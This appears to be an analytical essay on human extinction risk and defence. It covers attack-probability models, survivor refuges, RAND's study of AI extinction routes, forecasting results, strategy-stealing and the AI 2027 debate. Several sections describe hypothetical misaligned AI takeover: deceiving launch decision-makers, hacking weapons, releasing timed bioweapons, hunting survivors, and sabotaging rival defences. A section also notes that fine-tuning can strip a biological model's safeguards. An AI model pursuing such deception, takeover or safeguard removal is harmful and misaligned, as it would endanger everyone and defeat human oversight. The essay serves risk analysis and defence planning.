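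If there is one attempt a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (q), humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a millennium. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attempts, the defenders must reduce q to about 1 in 10,000. Four layers of defence would achieve this if each let through one attempt in ten, independently of the others.

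Defenders can also try to reduce M. If q is 1 per cent, cutting the attempts from 100 to 50 raises the chance of survival from 37 to 61 per cent. But if there are 8,000 attempts, cutting them to 4,000 makes almost no difference, because the chance of survival is practically zero either way.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the type-1 risk, because nobody knows whether one user of a new weapon could kill a million people, everyone, or some number in between. Going from a million to eight billion takes about 13 doublings. If the true figure is equally likely to fall within each doubling, halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only when it falls within one particular doubling, which is about 8 per cent of the time.

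All of this assumes that the danger stays the same. Suppose instead that the risk of extinction starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade. The first decade adds about 10 percentage points of risk, the second about 5 and the third about 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 82 per cent. If the risk halves only once a century, that chance drops to about 13 per cent. If the risk stops falling when it reaches 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival halves roughly every 700 years, so humanity eventually goes extinct. For humanity to last indefinitely, the protectors have to keep improving faster than the attackers. Whether superintelligence would let them do so is a separate question.

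### Sotos's model

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used similar arithmetic to suggest why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps they all discover biotechnology and it kills them. Let E be the number of people, groups, states or machines able to end a civilisation, and let P be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance of lasting y years is then

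C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Set this to one half and solve for y, and the median lifetime comes out at about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To get an idea of E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million authors, of whom nearly 180,000 had appeared on at least five papers. He suggests that a few innovations could soon give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of using it, E × P is 0.001 and civilisation's median lifetime is about 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance that it ends within the first decade.

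Sotos later imagines a million hospital staff who engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer. To keep the risk at the same level, each person's chance of ending civilisation would have to be below one in a billion per year, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If E, the number of people able to end civilisation, grows by 1 per cent a year, civilisation's median lifetime falls from 600 years to about 190.

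Over longer periods, almost nobody is left. With a median of 700 years, only one civilisation in 10^24 survives for 56,000 years. (That is roughly one for every star in the visible universe, which is why he thinks the model could explain the silence.)

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on guesses. Publishing five papers on genetics doesn't give anyone the ability to end civilisation, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. Nobody has measured P. Sotos defines the end of a civilisation as the loss of its ability to communicate between the stars, which could happen with billions of people still alive. He says one could substitute extinction, but E would then have to be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because killing everyone is harder than ending interstellar communication.

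Sotos expects readers to object that defenders would eventually find an answer to any weapon. He replies that there may be a million different attacks, and that if each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. This is a serious reply if every attack needs its own defence, but it is much weaker against broad defences such as clean indoor air, which can each counter many attacks.

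### Where the simple formula misleads

Real attempts aren't independent. Aum sprayed its yellow liquid at half a dozen places, but if the liquid was harmless, we learn hardly more from six releases than from one. Successful attacks would probably cluster too, since the first group to get a weapon right might inspire others or publish its method. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that terrorists with modest abilities might sabotage protections against some other danger. Such an attack could raise q for the next one even if it killed few people.

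All attempts also depend on whether an extinction weapon is possible. Suppose there is an even chance that no virus could ever kill everyone, so that q is zero, and an even chance that q is 2 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, for which the simple formula gives a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attempts. The right answer is about 50 per cent, because in half of the cases humanity was never in danger of extinction. Sotos argues that allowing P to vary around its average would only shorten a civilisation's life. That is true of differences between people, since one person who is certain to act is enough, but uncertainty about the general level of danger has the opposite effect.

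Attackers also differ greatly in competence. Imagine a thousand attempts, of which 999 are hopeless and one has a 50 per cent chance of working. If the police stop half of the hopeless ones, they can report hundreds of foiled plots without having reduced the risk of extinction. The competent attempt matters more than all the others together, and it is probably the hardest to find. A misaligned superintelligence would be an extreme case. It might make only one attempt, so the defenders would have to worry about its q and hardly at all about M.

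The simple formula ignores the fact that defenders learn. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A near miss with a virus might produce similar support, for better or worse. But defenders have to recognise a near miss before they can learn from it. Japanese police took samples of the slime that Aum sprayed over its neighbours in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The subway attack changed American policy, though specialists still argue about whether it led the United States to underestimate more conventional terrorism before September 2001.

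Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a good reason to be careful about treating humanity's survival so far as evidence that q is low. Nature and ignorant people try possible weapons only at random, whereas someone who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and would seem impossible to anyone who didn't know the chemistry. Yet a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could start a blaze that spread across the planet. A million years without fire would be almost no evidence that someone who knew the chemistry would fail if they tried to start one.

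Nielsen also notes that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends partly on facts that people might be able to change. A molecule that starts a pandemic in one population may do nothing in another that can already make the right antibodies. If defenders can make the recipe stop working, q falls for every later attempt that relies on it, even if they never detect the attacker.

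## Why killing everyone is harder than killing most people

Defenders can prevent extinction even if nearly everyone dies. A virus that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. To reduce eight billion people to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.99994 per cent. Killing 90 per cent takes one tenfold reduction and killing 99 per cent takes two, but reaching 5,000 takes slightly more than six. Each reduction is probably harder than the one before, because the people still alive are those the attack had trouble reaching, such as submarine crews, the winter staff of Antarctic stations, and islanders who see a ship a few times a year.

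It also matters how people survive. If the 800,000 survive by luck and are scattered evenly, a city of ten million has a thousand survivors and a village of 500 probably has none. If they survive because the virus never reached them, they are whole communities with their families, boats and fields. A few thousand people in such communities may give the species a better chance of surviving than a much larger number of lone survivors.

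*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that because people are widely dispersed and live in very different ways, a prediction of extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause enormous disruption supports only the early steps of an argument that everyone would die.

### How many survivors are enough

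Nobody knows the smallest number of people who could keep the species going. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, puts it at "a few thousand" in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Part of the reason for such figures is genetic. In a small, isolated population, the share of the original genetic variety that remains after t generations is roughly

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

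where N is the number of people who effectively contribute to the next generation, usually well below the head count. With N at 50, about 10 per cent of the variety is gone after ten generations. With N at 500, only about 1 per cent is. Conservation biologists have long used 50 and 500 as rough minimums for short-term and long-term survival, though some now want both doubled. If a third of the people count towards N, 500 means a community of 1,500.

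A minimum population based on genetics alone is likely to mislead, because a group can have enough genetic diversity to grow and still disappear. Fewer than thirty people, mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and the Tahitians with them, settled Pitcairn Island in 1790. Most of the men died violently within ten years, yet by 1856 the islanders numbered nearly 200. The Norse colony in Greenland was much larger, with probably a couple of thousand people at its height, but it disappeared in the fifteenth century. Historians still argue about how many died and how many left.

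Population growth would eventually take survivors out of danger. At 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people would become a million in a little over five centuries. They wouldn't need to rebuild industry to avoid extinction, since humans lived without it for some 300,000 years, often in small numbers. That is a fairly strong reason for hope, but hunter-gatherers knew how to live off the land, and survivors such as a submarine crew mostly wouldn't. The land might also be in bad shape. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes a warning from RAND's researchers that extinction could remain likely even with a viable surviving population, because so few people would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

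Whether survivors could rebuild civilisation is a separate question. They would have books, tools and domesticated crops, but people have already mined the most accessible coal and ore. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent collapse as an existential disaster distinct from extinction. They also distinguish extinction from the earlier point at which a population can no longer reproduce.

### Three attempts to describe an extinction

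RAND's study, published in May 2025, is the most direct test of whether AI could kill everybody. Vermeer worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

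Their nuclear case covered three ways in which AI might bring about a war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, through political messages or by faking technical data. Or it might break into the weapons' control systems. In none of these cases did the researchers find a plausible route to extinction. Even if every one of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off over the places with the most to burn, Vermeer writes, they would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all farmland. (Doing less damage than that meteor is not very comforting in itself, but their conclusion was about extinction, and they still expected a cataclysm.)

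The pathogen case worried the researchers more. They thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 per cent lethal, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would shut themselves off, and the attacker would have to infect them or kill them in another way while the people who keep power stations and data centres running were dying too. With present infrastructure, the AI system would almost certainly lose its own electricity. The researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but they would not rule it out.

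Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interference with the climate, came closest to disproving the report's hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but admits it is unclear what AI would contribute.

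Islands offer no protection against a gas that changes the whole atmosphere, so this kind of attack removes the defender's last layer. But it would be slow and easy to notice. A hundred factories, each making 100,000 tonnes of such a gas a year, would take thirty years to make 300 million tonnes, and the attacker would have to hide either the released gas or the tanks storing it. This looks like a bad plan against aligned superintelligences that monitor chemical production, though a much faster industry would need less time.

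From the three cases the researchers drew four things an AI system would need. It would have to

- aim at extinction,
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants,
- persuade or deceive people into helping, and stay hidden long enough,
- keep working after the people who maintain it are gone.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI's attempt to kill everyone would fail if it lacked any of the four capabilities. But Vermeer finds it plausible that somebody could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

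The last requirement is especially hard for human attackers to meet. A doomsday cult can release a virus, but it can't easily spend the next ten years searching islands for survivors, especially if its own members are dying. Its weapon therefore has to reach everyone more or less by itself. A superintelligence with its own robots and power supply could keep searching for survivors after the first attack.

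RAND treated the three methods separately for most of the study, which probably makes extinction look harder than it is. RAND acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on any population centres that survived a pathogen. If three independent attacks each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive, 8,000 of eight billion people would be left. Real attacks wouldn't be independent. People in remote places would tend to escape all three, but the survivors of a pandemic would be worse fed and worse organised when the next attack came.

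### Why forecasters doubted extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months 169 people argued about the century's risks and revised their estimates. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Extinction therefore included cases with survivors, and by Vermeer's estimate humanity could recover in some of them.

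*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the nuclear ones. The last column below is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| Cause, by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
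| Any | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what any single forecaster believed. Still, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, but extinction by AI was about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this is because AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

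Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a small Pacific island. They disagreed a great deal about nuclear winter. Many also doubted that an AI could manage the logistics of killing everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and another said that a single uncontacted tribe could survive the worst bioweapon. A third team compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't bother to exterminate because raccoons pose no threat.

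The raccoon comparison is about motive, and it works only if the machine considers whether killing everyone is worth the effort. It doesn't apply to an attacker who wants everyone dead as an end in itself. Other forecasters answered the logistical argument by saying that a very advanced AI system might invent methods nobody has thought of.

The arguments about remote islands are more useful here than these percentages. The forecasts closed in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and some participants later complained that others had made little effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so the superforecasters' track record is no longer much of a reason to prefer their lower figures.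 Most of the estimates also cover futures without superintelligence. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who imagined human-level general AI by 2070 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.

### Building places to survive

Islands and submarines are accidental refuges. A missile submarine carries about 150 people, nearly always far more men than women, and runs short of food after a few months. A purpose-built refuge would have to keep people away from the danger, feed them until it passed, and hold a group that could rebuild the population afterwards.

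Isolation protected American Samoa during the influenza pandemic of 1918. It shut out ships and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. But American Samoa's governor knew that influenza was coming. The cult's virus spreads before anyone feels ill, so people who enter a refuge after the alarm may bring it with them. The refuge therefore needs people who are already living there before the virus starts to spread.

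Suppose each refuge changes its crew once a year and stays shut in between, with the crew changes spread across the year. If the virus spreads for three months before anyone notices, about a quarter of the refuges will have let in new people during that time. The other three quarters will be free of the virus, provided that they stay shut once it is detected. Longer stays would protect more refuges, but fewer people would volunteer.

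Food would be a small part of the cost. One person eats roughly a quarter of a tonne of dry food a year, so 5,000 people need about 6,000 tonnes to last five years. At $500 a tonne, that is about $3 million. Building and staffing would cost far more. If construction costs $1 million per person and each resident earns $100,000 a year, 5,000 places would cost $5 billion to build and $500 million a year to staff. Construction and one year of staffing would together cost about 0.005 per cent of one year's world output. These prices are guesses, but the world could still afford it if they were a hundred times higher.

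The bill also doesn't grow with every new attacker, since a refuge that can outlast one virus can outlast most viruses.

Putting all 5,000 people in one place would be foolish. If each refuge has a 50 per cent chance of failing, a single large one has a 50 per cent chance of losing everyone in it. With ten refuges of 500 that fail independently, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least four survive, which would leave a combined population of at least 2,000 if the survivors could find each other. Refuges built to the same plan probably wouldn't fail independently, so it would be better to vary their air systems, locations and food. Frozen sperm and eggs could supply some of the genetic variety that a small group lacks.

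An aligned superintelligence could make refuges much better. It could dig deeper and build faster, grow food without sunlight, recycle air and water for decades, and treat illnesses that a small medical team couldn't. It could monitor conditions outside and tell residents when it's safe to leave, perhaps with a vaccine ready. Afterwards it could teach 500 office workers to farm, or do much of the farming itself. The main constraint is lead time, since the refuges have to be built and occupied before an attack.

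If an attacker first disabled the protecting superintelligences, people in a refuge that needed one to run its air supply would die. The residents should be able to keep the refuge running by hand, even if they do it badly.

A determined group might also get a member onto a refuge's staff. And leaders who had a safe place for themselves might be less afraid to start a war. Filling refuges with ordinary families instead of officials would probably help, although it would make it harder to persuade officials to pay for them.

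### An attacker that does not go away

All of this assumes that the danger ends before the supplies run out. That assumption is reasonable for a nuclear war or for a virus that dies out with its hosts, but wrong for an attacker that wins, stays, and can keep looking for people.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replies to RAND that anyone seizing power normally kills a small part of the population and gets the rest to give in. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or about 0.01 per cent. The organisation argues that an AI system could take control in a similar way and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. It also criticises RAND for guessing which three weapons something much smarter than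 its researchers would choose.

Rotterdam is a slightly misleading example, because the German army had already overrun much of the country. A commenter also complained that the reply changes the subject from extinction to loss of control, which is partly fair, since a conquered population is still alive. But the reply's main point still holds, because RAND asked how an attacker could kill people who were free to hide and fight back, and an attacker in full control would face much less hiding and resistance.

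The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose there are a hundred refuges, each able to sustain a population by itself, and a single attack destroys any given one with probability 90 per cent, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997 per cent. Now suppose a persistent attacker has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding any given refuge. The chance that at least one is left after t years is

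1 − (1 − 0.9^t)^100

If an attacker keeps searching for 100 refuges, and each remaining refuge has an independent 10 per cent chance of being found and destroyed each year, at least one is practically certain to survive for ten years. The chance falls to about 40 per cent after fifty years and 0.3 per cent after a hundred. Building another hundred refuges would delay this decline by only six or seven years. Having many refuges therefore helps much more against a single attack than against a long search.

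An attacker could kill everyone without searching for survivors. One team in the forecasting tournament imagined an AI system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on animals. *Extinction of the human species* also mentions technology that gradually makes the environment uninhabitable as an unintended consequence.

Waste heat is a less exotic example. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines release extra heat equal to a fraction f of that sunlight, the temperature at which the planet radiates, now about 255 kelvin, rises to roughly

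255 × (1 + f)^(1/4)

Even if nobody was trying to kill anyone, an industry that ran on nuclear power and doubled every year would reach f = 0.1 in a little over nine years and warm the planet by about 6 degrees, not counting knock-on effects. After twelve years, the warming would be about 35 degrees. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway.

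RAND's researchers concluded that, in the three scenarios they examined, extinction was not plausible unless somebody intended it. That seems right for those scenarios, but it doesn't carry over to an industry like this one. A bunker wouldn't help for long on a planet that stayed too hot, though settlements beyond Earth might help if the machines left them alone.

As long as some aligned superintelligences are still fighting, they make it harder for an attacker to kill the remaining people. An attacker at war can't freely search every valley or build power stations wherever it likes. If their resistance cut the yearly chance of finding a given refuge from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected number of undiscovered refuges would take about 460 years, instead of 44, to fall from a hundred to one.

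## Whether superintelligence helps the defender as much as the attacker

An attacker with a superintelligence could invent weapons that no human has thought of. Optimists answer that the protectors could invent them too. If the protectors have AI systems as capable as the attacker's, and more computers and laboratories, they should usually discover a new weapon first and have a defence ready before anybody uses it.

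The claim about discovery is plausible. Suppose the protectors put 99 times as much effort as the attackers into looking for possible weapons, and each side's chance of finding a given weapon first is proportional to its effort. The protectors then have a 99 per cent chance of finding each weapon first. As with software flaws, that may not be enough. If there are a hundred weapons to find, and the outcomes are independent, the protectors find all of them first only about 37 per cent of the time. A head start helps a great deal. If the protectors have already found ninety of the hundred when the attackers begin looking, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding the other ten first.

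But a protector can know about a weapon for years without having a defence against it. Engineers have understood long-range nuclear missiles since the 1950s, yet no country can reliably stop a large attack with them. Looking for weapons is also dangerous, because someone might leak or steal the results. Nielsen (2026) left a section on particular pandemic viruses out of *Which Future?*, the published version of his talk. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect such details. Protectors would have this problem on a much larger scale, because they would have to tell many people what to defend against without teaching anyone how to attack.

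### Stealing the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a more careful version of the optimistic argument. He assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

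The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor, who imagines dividing the people into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, none should fall behind it, and people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. For example, if the AI makes money by running a company, an aligned AI can run the same sort of company and pay the profits to people.

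Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but close enough to be a useful default, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that nobody learns how to align AI, because then people can't copy any strategy that begins with building a very smart machine. Four others mostly affect whose values shape the far future: values may drift from one generation to the next, institutions may pursue their own ends, some ideologies may be easier to spread than others, and civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, with consequences that are hard to predict.

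The other six matter more for survival. People have fragile bodies, and a machine whose only goal is making paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. The protectors can't make an equivalent threat, though Christiano notes that the machine may depend on fragile infrastructure of its own. As a last resort, he suggests putting people into storage and reviving them later, which he thinks would be workable but almost certainly won't be necessary.

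People's minds are fragile too. If an aligned AI does "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can leave Paul alive and change what he wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but most people would refuse to live like that.

A minority can also gain by caring less about survival. If 1 per cent of the world's agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, the other 99 per cent can't copy the threat, because they don't want the world destroyed. Reckless agents can also gain an advantage by using technologies that risk killing everyone. Christiano worries less about this second problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

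The two remaining exceptions reduce what the protectors can put into defence. Unaligned AI systems with simple goals may find it easier to cooperate than people do. People also want things besides influence over the future. Christiano imagines that the AI uses all its resources to gain influence while people use a tenth of theirs. The protectors' 99 per cent then counts as 9.9, so they can stop attacks with a cost ratio k of up to about 10 instead of 99.

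The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence, so it is a weak guarantee against extinction. Protectors can copy the way an attacker gets rich or builds robots, but releasing a copy of a plague doesn't stop the plague. Even if strategy-stealing works perfectly, it only preserves the protectors' advantage of 99 to 1, and they still lose to a weapon with a k of 200. Christiano expects that in practice a majority would often stop a minority directly instead of imitating it. That seems right, but whether the majority can do so depends on the weapon.

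In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI system that respects its user's wishes will also go along with the user's mistakes. The user may never approve a plan that is too subtle for them to understand, whereas an unaligned AI needs no approval. Christiano replied that the user would ask for something general, such as making money and keeping control of it, and that the AI should follow what the user would want on reflection. Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when he argued that the system is safe and broad ones when he argued that it is competitive, and they didn't settle the disagreement. The objection matters for defence because an AI that has to explain every countermeasure to a minister will be slower than an attacker that doesn't have to explain its actions.

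### Nielsen's case against relying on good AI

Nielsen's essays of 2025 and 2026 contain the most developed argument on the other side. It has roughly four premises:

1. Understanding that is deep enough to do great good can also do great harm.
2. Superintelligence will speed up the discovery of harmful technologies, perhaps including a recipe for ruin.
3. Guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse dangerous requests, will not stay on every system.
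4. Protection spreads at the speed of institutions, which is slower than discovery.

Nielsen concludes that aligning particular AI systems doesn't make humanity safe, and may even make things worse by bringing superintelligence sooner. In the 2025 essay, he also gives what he considers the best sceptical response, which is that police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment will deal with threats as they arise, with help from superintelligence. He expects this to work well in the short term but is much less confident about the medium term.

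**The same scientific understanding can be used to help or to harm.** Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. The two uses are even closer in gene therapy. Doctors want viruses that enter human cells and avoid the immune system without causing harm, and someone who learns how to make a virus less harmful has often learned how to make it more so.

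The harm and the help may not be equally large. Nielsen says that whether deeper understanding tends to do more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe. Attackers also sometimes lack something other than knowledge. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor said publicly that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later produced plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

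**Superintelligence speeds up the search for new threats.** Nielsen points out that "a very slow-moving species" discovered every threat we know of. Superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. But a faster search can find a recipe for ruin only if one exists. Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely that one does, and admits that neither of them could prove his own view.

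Nielsen also argues, in the optimists' favor, that there are so many possible technologies that nobody will ever invent most of them, so what people discover depends on where they look. Aligned superintelligences could therefore avoid the most dangerous areas of research, or explore them only in secure laboratories. This would greatly reduce the chance that someone discovers a terrible weapon by accident, but it would do little to stop a cult that is deliberately looking for one.

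**Further training can undo safeguards.** Evo 2, a biological AI model from the Arc Institute, was trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The model was very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. Nielsen is nearly certain that anyone could quickly undo this by training the model further on the missing viruses, and the developers' paper warns that further training may bypass the precaution. Gene therapy companies have a good commercial reason to do this training.

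The best reply is that guardrails don't have to stay on every system if the protectors' systems stay well ahead of the unguarded ones. Nielsen calls stably aligned, powerful AI "an oxymoron", which is too strong, since removing the guardrails from one model doesn't change the others. His comparison with fire is more convincing. People have protected themselves from fire with building materials, alarms and fire codes, not by inventing a safe match.

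**Protection improves only as fast as institutions adapt.** Starting a fire costs almost nothing. In 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it, together about 1.9 per cent of its economy. The country can easily afford this, so fire is a fairly hopeful example for defenders, but people took millennia to develop the defences. Nielsen doubts that institutions could adapt quickly to a sudden change. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who claimed to be an expert in explosives and told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

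Some institutions do adapt well. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Nielsen explains that airlines lose money as soon as a plane crashes, so the market rewards safety. Markets are much worse at preventing harm that is slow or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Airlines also had earlier crashes to learn from.

Protection may be limited more by will than by money. Nielsen repeats an observation, probably first made by Carl Shulman, that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs at most a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, rich countries could probably afford to secure most of their buildings. Nielsen also expects disasters to make realistic some ideas that now look too slow or too ambitious. This reply is fairly strong if the early disasters are small enough.

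### What faster thinking leaves slow

Superintelligence would speed up research, design and planning more than work that depends on physical processes or other people. Cells would still take time to grow, and ships would still take days to cross an ocean. In January 2020, Moderna's researchers settled on the design of a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. The first people outside the trials received it eleven months later, and at the end of 2021 roughly four in ten people in the world had not had a dose of any Covid vaccine.

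Suppose that an attack takes 24 months of thinking and 2 months of physical work, while the defence takes 12 months of thinking and 24 months of physical work. (The numbers are invented, but many biological attacks probably look something like this.)

| | Now | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking and physical work both 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ready after | 26 months | 2.2 months | 8 days |
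| Defence ready after | 36 months | 24.1 months | 11 days |
| Lead time the protectors need | 10 months | 22 months | 3 days |

If both sides think faster by the same amount, the protectors need more than twice as much lead time, because faster thinking removes most of the attacker's delay but leaves most of the protectors' delay. Speeding up the physical work as well nearly closes the gap.

Superintelligence helps the protectors more than the attacker if the attacker has more to build, as with the industrial gases in RAND's study. Faster thinking alone wouldn't make that attack possible much sooner.

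Intelligence can also reduce how much has to be built. A clever design might replace an expensive air filter with a cheap one, and good planning could send the first million filters to the places where they matter most. It is hard to guess how large this reduction could be, but even a superintelligence would need some filters if the defence consists of filtering air.

Consent may be the hardest part of defense to speed up. People have to agree to have equipment installed in their homes, and a parliament still has to vote on a law even if a superintelligence can draft it in ten seconds. A superintelligence might be extremely good at persuading them, but if it won their consent through manipulation, they would have good reason to question whether it was still aligned.

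### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the few survivors.

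Vitalik Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing arriving by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then.

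Buterin does not expect people to come through such a war unharmed. He thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. He also states three conditions: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, the attacker must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded everybody that defence is unnecessary. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them, which could warn them even if somewhat less intelligent than the persuader.

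Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-writers had kept simple and short. He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to foil any particular plan, including a biological one. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He also thinks a rival six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger system could think of something the rival had missed or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, he expects the extra work of aligning a system would set a company back more than three months.

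The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine, because an AI takeover and building large-scale infrastructure would each take years. Who is right depends largely on how fast industry grows. Suppose both sides start with factories of the same size, but the attacker starts six months earlier.

| Time for industry to double | Attacker's industry compared with the protectors' |
|---|---|
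| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Davidson's six months hardly matter if growth is slow, but they could be fatal at the fastest growth rate in the table. Even then, protectors who began with 99 times as many factories as the attacker would be slightly ahead.

Buterin's proposal still benefits from fast growth. Suppose two billion buildings need filters and lamps, and the protectors can equip 10 million in the first year. The job takes nearly eight years if their output doubles every year, but about eleven months if it starts at the same rate and doubles every month. If the filters and lamps do stop the attack, having 64 times as many factories doesn't help the attacker, because the number of buildings is fixed.

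In a war between robot armies, the ratio matters a great deal. Kokotajlo's example is France, which could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to Consensus-1's drones. So Buterin and Davidson's argument is stronger where a fixed amount of protection is enough, and Kokotajlo's is stronger where the protectors must outfight the attacker. Where a fixed amount would otherwise be enough, a superintelligent attacker would presumably try to force a fight.

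Kokotajlo and Buterin also disagree about how much to rely on passive protection. Buterin wants to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers. Kokotajlo agrees when such protection is available, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible.

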